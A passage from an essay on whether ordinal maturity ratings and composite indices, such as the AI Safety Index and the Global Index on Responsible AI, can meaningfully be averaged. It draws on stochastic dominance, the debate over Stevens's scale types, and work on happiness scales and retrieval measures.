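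average = f(1) + s₁G(2) + s₂G(3) + s₃G(4) + s₄G(5)

Here G(2) is the share of items at level 2 or above, G(3) the share at level 3 or above, and so on. If we subtract one company's average from another's, f(1) cancels, and each step is multiplied by the difference between the two companies' shares.

- If the first company's share is never below the second's, no term is negative, so the first average is at least as high.
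- If the first company's share is lower at some level, make the step up to that level very large and keep every other step at 1. The negative term outweighs the rest, and the second company has the higher average.

In the table, 80% of C's items are at level 2 or above and 40% are at level 3. The figures are 60% and 40% for A, and 80% and 20% for B. C is never behind A or B, but A is ahead of B at level 3, and B is ahead of A at level 2 or above. When two companies have the same number of items, it is quicker to sort each company's ratings from highest to lowest and compare best with best, second best with second best, and so on. If the items have weights, the result holds for weighted shares.

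Economists call this condition first-order stochastic dominance. Chen, Oparina and colleagues (2019) note in *Have Econometric Analyses of Happiness Data Been Futile?* that the order of two averages survives every increasing recoding if and only if this condition holds, and that happiness surveys typically fail it. They describe how the economists Bond and Lang reversed nine of the best-known findings on happiness by transforming the scale of happiness that a statistical model inferred from people's answers. Whether maturity ratings meet the condition depends on how far apart the organisations are. A company with a real programme may well be ahead of one without at every level, but two similar companies will often each be ahead at some level.

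### When each item can be recoded separately

If the levels are not commensurable across items, we can recode each item separately, in any way that preserves the order of its levels. One company's average is then at least as high as another's under every set of recodings if and only if it is rated at least as high on every item. If it is also rated higher on at least one item, it dominates the other company item by item.

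If one company is at least as high as another on every item, its average is also at least as high, however we number the levels. To prove the converse, suppose the second company is ahead on some item. We can stretch that item's scale between the two companies' levels until this lead gives the second company the higher average, without changing the numbers on the other items.

Companies P and Q show the difference between the two results:

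| Item | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Bias evaluation | 2 | 3 |
| Incident logging | 4 | 2 |
| Outside testing | 3 | 2 |

P's sorted ratings are 4, 3, 2 and Q's are 3, 2, 2, so P has distributional dominance. P's average is 3 against 2.3 for Q, and P stays ahead under any order-preserving recoding applied to all three items alike. But Q is ahead on bias evaluation, by 3 to 2. If we renumber the levels of that item alone as 1, 2, 10, 11, 12, P's average is still 3 and Q's becomes 4.7. Someone could defend this numbering by arguing that bias evaluation catches hardly any real problems below level 3.

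Item-by-item dominance becomes rarer as the number of items grows. If two companies were equally likely to be ahead on each of ten items, independently and without ties, one of them would be ahead on all ten in an average of one comparison out of 512. Real ratings are less independent, because a company that takes one practice seriously tends to take others seriously too.

A more complex formula does not avoid this problem. Marichal and Mesiar (2009), in *Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale*, survey the rules that combine several ordinal ratings into one overall score. They report that, for scales without fixed end points, the order of the overall scores stays the same under every separate recoding of the items only if the overall score depends on a single item or is the same for everyone. They call a rule that returns one item's rating "dictatorial".

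### Why a median needs commensurable levels

The usual advice for ordinal data is to replace the average with a median. Chen and colleagues recommend this for happiness research. If everyone answers the same question, an increasing recoding changes the numbers but not who is in the middle, so it cannot reverse the order of two groups' medians. The same holds for the median organisation's level on a single item. Marichal and Mesiar show that it also holds across items on one shared scale, and that the minimum, the maximum and any other fixed position in the sorted list work too. (With an even number of ratings we have to take the lower or the upper of the two middle ones, because taking the midpoint would be averaging again.)

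A median across items with separate scales depends on how the levels are numbered, because finding the middle rating means deciding whether a 3 on one item is above a 2 on another. In the usual numbering, P's median is 3 and Q's is 2. Renumbering the levels 6 to 10 for bias evaluation and 11 to 15 for incident logging, while keeping 1 to 5 for outside testing, reverses that order. P then has 7, 14 and 3, with a median of 7, and Q has 8, 12 and 2, with a median of 8.

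This renumbering only added a constant to each item, so P's average is still two-thirds of a level above Q's. Averages can be compared even when the items' scales start in different places, provided their steps are comparable. Replacing averages with medians removes the need for comparable steps, but it requires the levels themselves to be comparable across different practices.

### Points inside a single rating

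Scoring even a single item can involve arithmetic on ordinal grades. In the model by Dotan and colleagues, an assessor grades coverage, robustness and input diversity as low, medium or high. To turn the three grades into a score, the scoring rule counts low as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3, and adds the points. Assessors see only a list of grade combinations and their scores, not the points.

| Total points | Score |
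|---|---|
| 3 | 1 |
| 4 or 5 | 2 |
| 6 or 7 | 3 |
| 8 | 4 |
| 9 | 5 |

A practice with one high and two lows has 5 points and scores 2, while a practice with three mediums has 6 points and scores 3. If high counted as 4 instead of 3, both would have 6 points. If it counted as 5, the first practice would have 7 points and the second 6. The first practice has more points whenever the step from medium to high is more than twice the step from low to medium.

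Provided that grades on the three metrics are commensurable, the rule's ranking depends on the points chosen only when it compares one high and two lows with three mediums. Three grades can form ten such combinations, which make 45 pairs. Distributional dominance settles 40 of these pairs, and the rule gives both combinations the same score in four of the other five.

But high coverage and high input diversity may not be equivalent. If they aren't, we have to keep track of which metric received which grade. This gives 27 possible sets of grades, and 234 pairs of them receive different scores. In 165 of these pairs, the practice with the higher score is at least as good on every metric. In the other 69, the ranking depends on a trade-off between metrics. For example, a practice with high coverage, medium robustness and low input diversity scores 3. One with low coverage, medium robustness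 and medium input diversity scores 2, although it consults a wider range of people. A company that cares most about consultation could reasonably rank the second practice higher.

Dotan and colleagues anticipate that organisations might not know how to interpret an aggregate score. Part of the difficulty is that a pillar average of 2.6 depends on the relative weights given to metrics and to statements, and neither set of weights is visible in the final figure.

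### The AI Safety Index

The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, gives AI companies overall grades. Its summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains, using evidence collected up to 3 June. Seven outside experts reviewed the evidence, and each gave letter grades in the domains they know best. The institute converts the letters into US university grade points, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. It averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averages the six domain scores to get the overall grade.

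| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | 0.88 |
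| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | 0.87 |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | 0.33 |

We can test the ranking on the domain letters alone, treating each domain as an item. The nine companies form 36 pairs. In 31 of them, one company's letters dominate the other's, meaning they are at least as high in every domain and higher in at least one. The overall scores rank 30 of those 31 pairs in the same order. Anthropic's letters dominate OpenAI's, OpenAI's dominate Google DeepMind's, and Google DeepMind's dominate those of all six other companies. These three therefore stay in that order, above the rest, whatever weights we use and however we number the letters, even if the numbering differs between domains.

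The other five pairs involve Meta or xAI. Meta is fourth overall, but it has a D- for current harms, where Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have a C-. If the published letters are converted to grade points, Z.ai would draw level with Meta only if current harms had about 44% of the total weight instead of a sixth. xAI does better than Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek on risk assessment and safety frameworks, and worse on current harms. If a C in one domain is equivalent to a C in another, distributional dominance ranks all five pairs in the published order.

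The one disagreement concerns Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Their letters are identical in five domains, and Alibaba Cloud has the higher letter in the sixth, governance, with a D- against an F. Yet Z.ai scores 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud 0.87. This is possible because each letter covers a range of averages and marks the bottom of that range. Anthropic's 2.66, for example, appears as a C+, which starts at 2.3, although it is very close to the 2.7 needed for a B-. Z.ai's averages must have been far enough above the bottom of their ranges to make up for the lower letter in governance. Nobody should conclude anything from the order of these two companies, because a company's overall score would rise by the same 0.01 if one of five reviewers changed a C- to a C in a single domain.

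The range of averages behind each letter also affects the comparison of the top two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI leads in risk assessment, although Anthropic and Google DeepMind have the same C+. OpenAI's unpublished average in that domain is therefore higher than Anthropic's, so Anthropic does not dominate item by item. *Comparing latent inequality with ordinal data* (2025) states that dominance in an underlying quantity implies dominance in the ordered categories made from it. A lack of dominance in the categories therefore rules it out in the underlying quantity, but dominance in the categories does not establish it. Anthropic keeps its distributional dominance here because it leads OpenAI on existential safety, where both have their lowest grade, and its other five letters, once sorted, are all higher than OpenAI's.

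These tests don't cover the first round of averaging, in which the institute combines the reviewers' grades. The points assigned to each grade matter in that round, especially at the bottom of the scale. Neighbouring grades are usually 0.3 or 0.4 apart, but the usual scale puts a D- at 0.7 and an F at 0. Suppose two reviewers give one company an F and a D+, and give another company two D-s. The first company averages 0.65 and the second 0.70. If an F were worth 0.4, as far below a D- as a D- is below a D, the first company would average 0.85 and rank higher. A third of the 54 domain grades are Fs, so the larger gap probably affects the lower half of the table quite often. A failure may deserve a large penalty, but universities chose this one for their own students, not for AI companies. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check how much difference the penalty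 makes.

### Weights as exchange rates

In a weighted average, the weights determine how large a gain on one item offsets a loss on another. If bias evaluation has a weight of 3 and incident logging a weight of 1, a company that drops one level on bias evaluation can keep the same score by rising three levels on logging. SaferAI's weighted percentages work the same way. With equal weights, as in the AI Safety Index, one extra grade point for information sharing offsets the loss of one grade point for existential safety.

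People often set weights by asking how important each item is, but the effect of a weight also depends on the numbers it multiplies, so importance alone does not determine the exchange rate between items. Doubling the weight on incident logging has the same effect on comparisons as numbering its levels 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 instead of 1 to 5. When items can be recoded separately, a weight therefore has no fixed meaning. Choosing weights sensibly requires deciding, for example, how many extra levels of incident logging would make up for a drop from regular to occasional bias evaluation. Such decisions are unnecessary when one company scores at least as high as another on every item and higher on at least one, because it then ranks higher under any positive weights.

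An indicator's weight is often a by-product of how designers group the indicators. The AI Safety Index weights its six domains equally, but they contain between 4 indicators (existential safety) and 10 (information sharing). An existential safety indicator therefore has, on average, two and a half times the influence of an information sharing indicator. Reviewers also decide how much each indicator matters within a domain. This lets an expert recognize when one failure makes several successes irrelevant, which a fixed formula would miss, but two reviewers can give the same letter grade for different reasons.

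### Equal dimensions in a country index

A composite index can contain many weights, which determine how far a gain on one component offsets a loss on another. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026), which covers 135 countries, gives equal weight to five dimensions: inclusion, ethics and sustainability, work and skills, safety, and governments' own use of AI. Within each dimension, government policy counts for 60%, enabling conditions such as the rule of law for 30%, and the engagement of civil society organisations for 10%.

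The weights of 60, 30 and 10 continue the logic of the first edition, for which the core team divided 100 points among the parts of the index using criteria that included relevance to responsible AI and the reliability of the data. Civil society has a low weight in the current edition partly because its data vary in availability and comparability. Limiting the influence of noisy data on a ranking is sensible, but it does not justify the implication of these weights that one point of policy makes up for six points of civil society engagement.

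Weighting the dimensions equally has consequences that probably nobody intended. A country's policy on fairness and non-discrimination is one of four policy indicators in the ethics and sustainability dimension, so it counts for 3% of the total (a quarter of 60% of 20%). Its share of electricity from low-carbon sources is one of two enabling conditions in the same dimension, so it also counts for 3% (half of 30% of 20%). When a statistical audit left out one indicator at a time, removing low-carbon electricity changed the rankings the most.

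Each policy indicator also contains exchange rates. A draft framework earns 1 point for its type, a guideline 7, and the strongest kind of binding document 12, so moving from a draft to a guideline adds more points than moving from a guideline to the strongest binding document. Each government initiative adds 2 points, up to 6. A guideline with three initiatives therefore scores at least 13, more than a binding document with only its 12 points for type, though a government might reasonably prefer the binding document.

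Most enabling conditions come from other datasets, and Adeleke and colleagues rescale each one so that the lowest country in the sample gets 0 and the highest gets 100. How much a difference on one condition counts relative to a difference on another therefore depends on which countries are in the sample. If the lowest country on cybersecurity dropped out, the range would shrink, and the same difference between two other countries would count for more. This could reverse the overall order of those two countries even though neither had changed.

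### Strength in one area, failure in another

An average lets high ratings make up for low ones, which is called compensation. A company with ratings of 5, 5, 5, 5 and 1 averages 4.2 and ranks above a company with five 4s. That ranking may be right if the items are small improvements that add up, but it is probably wrong if the 1 is for the ability to shut down a failing system. Anthropic's overall C+ similarly includes a D+ for existential safety, which readers can see only because the Future of Life Institute also publishes the domain grades.

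The country index has the same problem with worker protections. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) reports an average score of about 35 out of 100. AI literacy is the strongest area, with activity in 106 countries, while only 39 countries protect workers. The three policy indicators for labour and skills are labour protections, retraining and AI literacy. A country with full marks for retraining and literacy and none for labour protections gets 67 for policy in this dimension, more than a country with 60 on all three.

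The simplest way to limit compensation is to take the lowest rating as the overall result. This works under any order-preserving recoding applied to all items alike, but it requires levels to be comparable across items and ignores how the company does on every item except its worst. A median does not limit compensation reliably, because on a questionnaire with 59 statements, 29 could be at level 1 while the median was 3.

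The country index applies a penalty of 4% of a country's score for one documented government use of an AI system that poses unacceptable risks, rising to 10% for four or more. Adeleke and colleagues do not want good performance elsewhere to offset such failures, or at least not fully. But a country with 60 points and four such systems still gets 54, which puts it above a country with 50 points and none. The penalty also depends on where the scale's zero is, because a percentage of a score makes sense only on a ratio scale. If scores ran from 100 to 200 instead of 0 to 100, the first country would fall from 160 to 144 and rank below the second, at 150.

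Another option is the geometric average, which multiplies scores and takes a root, so that low scores pull the result down more. With two equally weighted parts, scores of 10 and 90 have an arithmetic average of 50 but a geometric average of only 30, below a country with 40 and 40. The geometric average also depends on where the scale's zero is set. The audit tested it on the country index, where many scores are zero, by adding 50 to every pillar score before multiplying and subtracting 50 at the end. With that adjustment, 10 and 90 average about 42, which is once again higher than 40 and 40. Even in this milder form, geometric averaging was among the changes that altered the rankings most.

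Adeleke and colleagues usefully publish a range of ranks for each country alongside its official rank. The ranges cover different weights and ways of rescaling, but leave out geometric averaging and each country's most extreme results. Norway ranks first throughout its range. China is officially 42nd, with a range from 40th to 72nd, and South Africa is officially 77th, with a range from 48th to 79th.

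## Whether the rule against arithmetic on ordinal ratings should be followed

Renumbering the maturity levels can change which of two companies has the higher average score, and many textbooks conclude from cases like this that nobody should average ordinal ratings. Researchers in medicine, psychology and economics still do so routinely. Methodologists have argued about the practice since the 1940s, and the same argument applies to AI governance scores.

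### Stevens's list of permitted statistics

The rule goes back to the four scale types that Stevens (1946) set out in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*. By 1951 he had matched each type with the statistics he considered permissible. He allowed medians and percentiles for ordinal scales, but means and standard deviations only for interval and ratio scales. Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, describe how textbooks turned these pairings into look-up charts. Some statistics programs refused to run an analysis until the user had declared a suitable scale type.

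The case for the rule is that if two equally good numberings put different companies ahead, the ratings do not establish which company is ahead. Larroulet Philippi, in *Against Prohibition*, adds that if we could draw a conclusion that holds under only one numbering, we could draw contradictory conclusions from the same ratings. The choice of numbering is also easy to miss. Zand Scholten and Borsboom (2009), in *A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers*, describe an ordinal mathematics test on which boys score significantly higher than girls, but squaring the scores makes the difference non-significant. A reader who sees only the first analysis cannot tell that the result depends on the numbering.

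Even Stevens conceded in 1951 that most of the scales that psychologists were using effectively were ordinal, and that researchers could invoke a "pragmatic sanction" for taking their means because this often led to fruitful results.

### Football numbers and raffle tickets

The most famous attack on the rule is a two-page humorous story, Lord's *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers* (1953). A retired professor sells two-digit cloth numbers to university football teams from a vending machine. The numbers only tell players apart, so they are nominal. The first-year team complains that its numbers are too low, and the professor asks a statistician whether this could be chance. The statistician calculates means and standard deviations, which Stevens's rule forbids for nominal data, and finds that chance is a very unlikely explanation. When the professor objects, the statistician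 replies that numbers behave the same way wherever they came from. The professor then draws many new samples from the machine, finds only two with a mean as low as the team's, and accepts that someone tampered with the machine.

A forbidden calculation had led to a sensible conclusion. Zand Scholten and Borsboom reply that the conclusion is about the machine, not the players. The numbers are nominal as labels for players, but their mean also indicates how far the machine is biased towards low numbers. They argue that this bias is measured on an interval scale, so the story obeys Stevens's rule.

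The test works because it checks whether the team's numbers were a random draw from the machine, and relabelling every number does not change whether they were. The same reasoning covers some uses of maturity ratings. If a consultancy assigns cases to two assessors at random and their average ratings are 3.4 and 2.6, an ordinary test can show that they probably do not rate alike. The test compares two rating processes and requires no assumption about the distance between levels. It does not support the claim that one group of companies is, on average, 0.8 levels more mature than another.

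Velleman and Wilkinson argue more generally that the scale type of data depends on the question they are used to answer. In their example, guests at a reception received raffle tickets numbered consecutively from 1, and the winning ticket was 126. One guest compared that number with her own to see whether she had won, which is a nominal use. She then remarked that there did not seem to be 126 people in the room, which treats the number as a count. Both uses are correct, but the second relies on the tickets having been handed out in order from 1. Maturity levels would need a similar fact before their numbers could stand for amounts.

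Velleman and Wilkinson also draw on the statistician John Tukey, who pointed out that real instruments are never perfectly calibrated. A slightly uneven thermometer does not strictly have an interval scale, yet treating its readings as a mere ranking would discard most of their information. This is a good argument against demanding perfection, but it is weaker for maturity scores. We can check a thermometer against a better one and learn that its errors are small, whereas nobody has a better instrument for checking whether the step from "documented" to "enforced" is the same size as the next one.

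### When the score defines the quantity

Another defence of averaging relies on the operational view of measurement, which Hand discusses alongside the representational view. On the operational view, a measuring procedure defines the quantity it measures, so maturity scores do not represent a separate "true" maturity that they could distort. A different numbering would measure a different quantity, so it would not be an equally good way of measuring the same one.

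Hand illustrates this with ten rocks, ranked by which scratches which and numbered 1 to 10. A new rock gets the number of the softest of the ten that scratches it. On the representational view, the mean hardness of a sample of rocks makes no sense, because only the order of the ten numbers reflects anything about the rocks. On the operational view it does, because anyone with the same ten rocks can reproduce the result and use it to predict the average for other samples.

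Many maturity scores could be defended in this way. A regulator could require a composite score of at least 3 under a published method, and whether a company met it would be a matter of fact. Hand quotes the measurement theorist Reinhard Niederée, who thought the approach suited bureaucrats who need plausible decision rules but begged the question in many scientific and practical settings. Hand is more sympathetic, because shared conventions let people discuss a subject and an operational score is useful if it predicts other things well.

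This defence requires a well-defined procedure, and a rubric that leaves assessors to decide what counts as "systematic" may not provide one. It also rules out treating the score as maturity in the everyday sense. If one model numbers its levels 0 to 3 and another numbers them 1, 2, 4 and 8, the two define different quantities, so a company can improve on one and decline on the other without contradiction. Readers want to know whether a company controls its AI systems better than it did last year. An operational score can help with that only if somebody has shown that it predicts, for example, fewer or less serious incidents.

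### What a statistical test assumes

Data can meet every assumption of a statistical test and still lead to a conclusion that depends on which numbers were assigned to the ratings. *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses* (Williams, 2021) distinguishes a test's assumptions from Stevens's worry about what the numbers represent. The assumptions concern matters such as the distribution of the numbers and rarely include scale type. People often defend averages by saying that their data meet these assumptions, but this does not address Stevens's worry.

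Williams imagines four people who rate their satisfaction with life, each giving a different one of four answers. The two most satisfied people own pets, and the other two do not, so the pet owners have the higher average under any numbering that keeps the order. If we number the answers 1, 2, 3 and 4, a standard t-test gives a p-value of 0.11, which researchers would not usually call significant. If we number them 1, 2, 9 and 10, to reflect a wide gap between dissatisfied and satisfied, the p-value is 0.008. Four people are far too few for a real study, but the example shows that significance can depend on the numbering even when the direction of the difference does not.

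Williams also rejects the common belief that adding up many ordinal items produces an interval scale. A sum of many items may follow a bell curve more closely, which helps meet a statistical test's assumptions, but it provides no way to tell whether two differences are equal. A composite of 59 governance statements therefore gives no more reason to assume equal steps than a single statement does.

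Williams concludes that researchers would do better to examine the assumptions of their analyses than to restrict themselves to Stevens's list of permitted statistics. This is sound advice for research, but it doesn't settle whether maturity scores justify saying that one company is more mature than another.

### How much an assessor has to believe about spacing

Larroulet Philippi accepts that the spacing between ratings matters, and asks how much we need to know about it. He compares two sets of four minerals on Mohs' scale of hardness, which runs from 1 to 10. Set A has ratings of 1, 2, 3 and 8, and set B has 2, 2, 3 and 3. The order of the ratings alone can't settle which set is harder on average, because A contains both the softest mineral and the hardest. Removing a 2 and a 3 from each set leaves 1 and 8 in A, and 2 and 3 in B. A is therefore harder on average exactly when the difference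 in hardness between 3 and 8 is greater than the difference between 1 and 2. Someone who believes this can conclude that A is harder on average without believing that all the steps on the scale are equal.

Every comparison of averages depends on a condition of this kind, which Larroulet Philippi labels K. He then asks what the ratings should do to our confidence if we are unsure about K. Let H be the hypothesis that A is higher on average. The ratings tell us that H is true exactly when K is. If our opinions about H and K were independent beforehand, then

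probability of H after the ratings = P(H)P(K) / [P(H)P(K) + P(not H)P(not K)]

An assessor who starts at 50% on H and is 80% sure of K should end at 80% on H. Starting from 30%, the assessor should end at 63%. The ratings count in favour of H whenever K is more likely than not. (The formula leaves out errors in the ratings themselves.)

Larroulet Philippi shows that the strict rule can't be defended by claiming to be always exactly 50% sure of K, because that claim is incoherent. Suppose the hardest mineral in set A were rated 7 instead of 8. K would then require the distance from 3 to 7 to exceed the distance from 1 to 2, which is harder to satisfy than the original condition. Someone who believes that 8 is harder than 7 cannot consistently give both conditions the same probability.

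The argument works equally well for maturity levels, and an assessor can quickly check how much it requires them to assume about the sizes of the steps between levels. For each step of the scale, subtract the second group's share of ratings above that step from the first group's share. Add up the positive differences and, separately, the sizes of the negative ones, and divide the first total by the second. If the largest step is less than this many times the size of the smallest, the first group has the higher average. This is because each positive difference is multiplied by at least the size of the smallest step, and each negative one by at most the size of the largest.

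In the invented survey, average maturity rose from 2.0 to 2.3 as beginners caught up and leaders fell back. The share at level 2 or above rose by 32 points and the share at level 3 or above by 6, while the share at level 4 fell by 8. The ratio of gains to losses is 38 to 8, or 4.75. To say that the average rose, an assessor must believe that the last step is smaller than the sum of four times the first step and three-quarters of the second. Many assessors would accept that. For the two companies that tied on ten items, the ratio is 1, so the result depends on which step the assessor believes is larger.

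These beliefs need grounds, and Larroulet Philippi finds some in the history of Mohs' scale, which nearly every textbook presents as purely ordinal. Besides testing which minerals scratched which, Friedrich Mohs drew a file across many specimens, noted how much they resisted and how much noise they made, and chose reference minerals that seemed reasonably evenly spaced. Modern tests, which press a point into the mineral, show that the steps increase regularly, each about 60% larger than the one before, except for a much larger last step.

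Larroulet Philippi describes these steps as not wildly different. That is fair for neighbouring steps, but growth of 60% a step makes the step from 8 to 9 about 27 times the step from 1 to 2. In another of his examples, set A has ratings of 3, 3 and 4 and set B has 1, 3 and 5. Set A has the higher average on Mohs' numbers (3.3 against 3.0), but with steps of the sizes he reports, set B is harder on average. Averaging the numbers therefore gives the wrong answer here, and someone who knew the spacing would have rejected condition K. Knowing that a scale contains more information than order does not justify treating its steps as equal.

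Maturity rubrics seldom have anything like Mohs' file behind them. Their designers usually write the levels first and meet the organisations later. An assessor could still have grounds for some beliefs about spacing:

- Levels may have quantities attached, as the anchors for AI adoption in Barr's index do, although those quantities show that the steps are unequal.
- Experience of helping companies move up may show how much work each step usually takes.
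- Sometimes we already know which of two groups is ahead. Larroulet Philippi notes that people living in safety are surely happier than people struggling to survive a civil war, so if their ratings cross, we learn something about the spacing.

None of these helps an assessor much on its own. The work needed to move up a level need not match the protection gained. We may also learn little from obvious cases, because a bank with a large risk team will usually be ahead of a startup with none at every level, and any spacing between the levels is then consistent with that ranking.

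A composite score requires more beliefs about how steps compare than the mineral example does. Larroulet Philippi compares groups on a single scale, where every rating uses the same steps. A questionnaire with 59 statements and five levels has 236 steps, and unless the levels are commensurable, an assessor needs some view of how all those steps compare. He also warns that a comparison is biased when the groups differ systematically in how they use the scale. For example, if assessors in banking expect more for a 4 than assessors in retail do, a comparison of the two sectors' averages will be biased.

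### How wrong averages can be

Psychologists mostly ignore the rule. In *Analyzing Ordinal Data with Metric Models*, Liddell and Kruschke (2018) searched three leading psychology journals for articles that mentioned Likert scales, which run from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Every article that analysed ordinal data treated the numbers as if they had a unit. Liddell and Kruschke showed that this can make averages differ when the underlying quantity does not, hide a real difference, or reverse an effect. Averaging over several items did not solve the problem.

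Suppose, for example, that maturity in each of several sectors follows a bell curve, and that assessors assign level 1 to scores below 0, level 2 from 0 to 1, level 3 from 1 to 2, level 4 from 2 to 3, and level 5 above 3. Also suppose that most organisations are at the bottom of the scale, as is plausible for a new field.

| Sector | Underlying average | Standard deviation | Average rating | Compared with retail |
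|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 0 | 1 | 1.68 | |
| Banking | 0 | 2 | 2.03 | false alarm |
| Health | −0.3 | 2 | 1.87 | reversed |
| Energy | −0.7 | 2 | 1.68 | miss |

Although the boundaries between levels are evenly spaced, a sector's average rating rises with the spread of maturity within it, because level 1 has no lower limit. In a sector that varies widely, very immature organisations get the same 1 as slightly immature ones, while very mature ones get 4s and 5s. Sectors in which a few firms are far ahead of many that have barely started are at particular risk of looking better than they are.

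Liddell and Kruschke recommend ordered-probit models, which treat each rating as showing which interval an unobserved, normally distributed quantity falls into. These models would recover the underlying averages in the table, because the example was built to fit them. With real ratings, the normal distribution is an assumption. Hand makes this point about any scale whose numbers someone has chosen to follow a normal distribution. Numbers chosen to follow a different distribution would preserve the order of the things measured just as well, but might reverse a comparison of means.

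Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, turned this freedom into an attack on happiness research. Suppose a model puts retail at an average of 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and health at −0.3 with a standard deviation of 2. Retail is ahead. Now replace each value x by e^(cx), which keeps the order but makes each step larger than the one below. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the new average is e^(cμ + c²σ²/2). The spread now raises the average, and health overtakes retail once c exceeds

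2 × (difference in means) / (difference in squared standard deviations) = 2 × 0.3 / (4 − 1) = 0.2

At c = 0.2, each unit step is about 22% larger than the one below it, and nobody could rule out such a pattern for maturity. If the group with the higher mean also has the larger spread, a transformation that shrinks the steps towards the top can reverse the order instead. This method fails only when the two spreads are equal.

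But the stretch required can be enormous. If one sector averages 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and another averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1.2, the order reverses only when each step is about 94 times the one below it. In *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, Kaiser and Vendrik (2020) argued that reversals require people to use the answer scale in a strongly non-linear way, and that the evidence suggests people use it roughly linearly. They found reversals impossible or implausible for almost all the variables they examined in German survey data.

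Some findings about the answers themselves need no such defence. Larroulet Philippi uses the economist Richard Easterlin's 1974 figures for the United States, where 4% of the highest income group said they were not very happy, against 13% of the lowest. The shares answering "fairly happy" or below were 41% and 68%. The richer group therefore has the higher average whatever numbers we give the three answers, as long as the numbers keep the answers in order. Bond and Lang's method can still reverse such a result by assuming large differences in happiness among people who all gave the top or bottom answer, but respondents reported no such differences.

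Users of maturity scores can therefore take only limited reassurance from the happiness debate. Kaiser and Vendrik could draw on research into how people use answer scales, but no comparable body of research exists on how assessors space the levels of an AI governance rubric. The size of the stretch needed is still informative, but we have less reason to call any particular stretch implausible.

### Two disputes from computing

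Software engineers had a similar argument in the 1990s about measures of program complexity. Some researchers wanted to ban the more powerful statistical methods on any measure not shown to have an interval scale, and the software researcher Horst Zuse argued that complexity measures should be additive. Briand, El Emam and Morasca (1995), in *On the Application of Measurement Theory in Software Engineering*, opposed both demands. When two blocks of code are joined, their sizes add, but the complexity of the result also depends on how the blocks interact, so there is no reason to expect complexity to add too. AI governance practices interact similarly. An incident log and a process for reviewing incidents each do little without the other, so the sum of their ratings leaves out what they achieve together.

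Briand and colleagues argued that a young field looking for patterns should not give up its best tools, that the usual statistical methods tolerate unequal steps between ratings fairly well, and that rank-based methods are more likely to miss real effects. This is persuasive for research. Someone studying whether maturity scores predict incidents across several hundred companies can use averages as a first look, and others can check any pattern that appears. A procurement team that rejects a supplier for scoring 3.1 against a rival's 3.2 has no such check on its decision, and a different spacing of the rating levels most easily reverses small differences like this one.

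The dispute over search engines is even closer, because it concerns which averages to publish in a league table. A common measure, reciprocal rank, gives a search engine 1 point if the first relevant result is in first place, 1/2 if in second, 1/3 if in third, and so on. Suppose one engine puts the first relevant result in first place for one query and fourth for another, while a rival puts it in second place both times. The first engine averages 0.625 and the rival 0.5. If we average the positions instead, the rival does better, with 2 against 2.5, because a lower position is better.

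In *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation* (2021), Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr argued that reciprocal rank and most other popular information retrieval measures do not have interval scales. They replaced each measure's values with their ranks, so that neighbouring values were equally far apart, and re-ran comparisons of systems on standard test collections. This changed, on average, 25% of the decisions about which systems differed significantly, some from significant to insignificant and some the other way.

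The computer scientist Alistair Moffat objected that an interval scale need not have evenly spaced values. If second place is half as useful to searchers as first, he argued, then 1 and 1/2 are the right numbers, and replacing them with evenly spaced values distorts a sound measurement. In their *Response to Moffat's Comment* (2022), Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr reply that an interval scale has to rest on equally spaced objects in the real world. The standard proof requires that whenever one difference is larger than another, some object divides the larger difference so that one part equals the smaller.

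Moffat seems right that unevenly spaced values can come from an interval scale, as temperature readings of 1, 2 and 40 °C do. But Ferrante and colleagues have a point about the need for proof, since we can trust those readings only because thermometers have been checked at many temperatures in between. The 25% figure therefore shows how much the choice of spacing matters, but not which choice was wrong. Equal spacing is as much an assumption as reciprocals are, and maturity models make it by default when they number their levels 1 to 5.

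Moffat at least said that evidence about how useful people find each page of results would justify the numbers. Designers of maturity models rarely name the quantity their steps are supposed to measure, so nobody can begin to collect evidence that would justify their numbers.

### What both camps accept

Defenders and critics of the rule are closer than they sound. Hand, who defends the importance of scale types, distinguishes calculating a statistic from interpreting it, and allows almost any calculation in a search for patterns. Velleman and Wilkinson, who reject the rule, still want analysts to check at the end whether the scale their conclusion requires is reasonable for the data. Larroulet Philippi grants that if we know only the order of a scale's steps, we cannot compare averages unless one group dominates the other. So both sides would let a company average its maturity scores, but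 would ask what justifies concluding from the average that the company is ahead.

They could also agree on a check that Hand used in a clinical trial with the answers none, mild, moderate and severe. He suggests fixing the lowest answer at 0 and the highest at 1, trying all values for the middle two that keep the order, and seeing whether the conclusion changes. He adds that we may care only about the numberings we consider reasonable. On a four-level maturity scale, this check takes a few minutes in a spreadsheet, and it lets them discuss the sizes of the three steps between levels instead of arguing about scale types.

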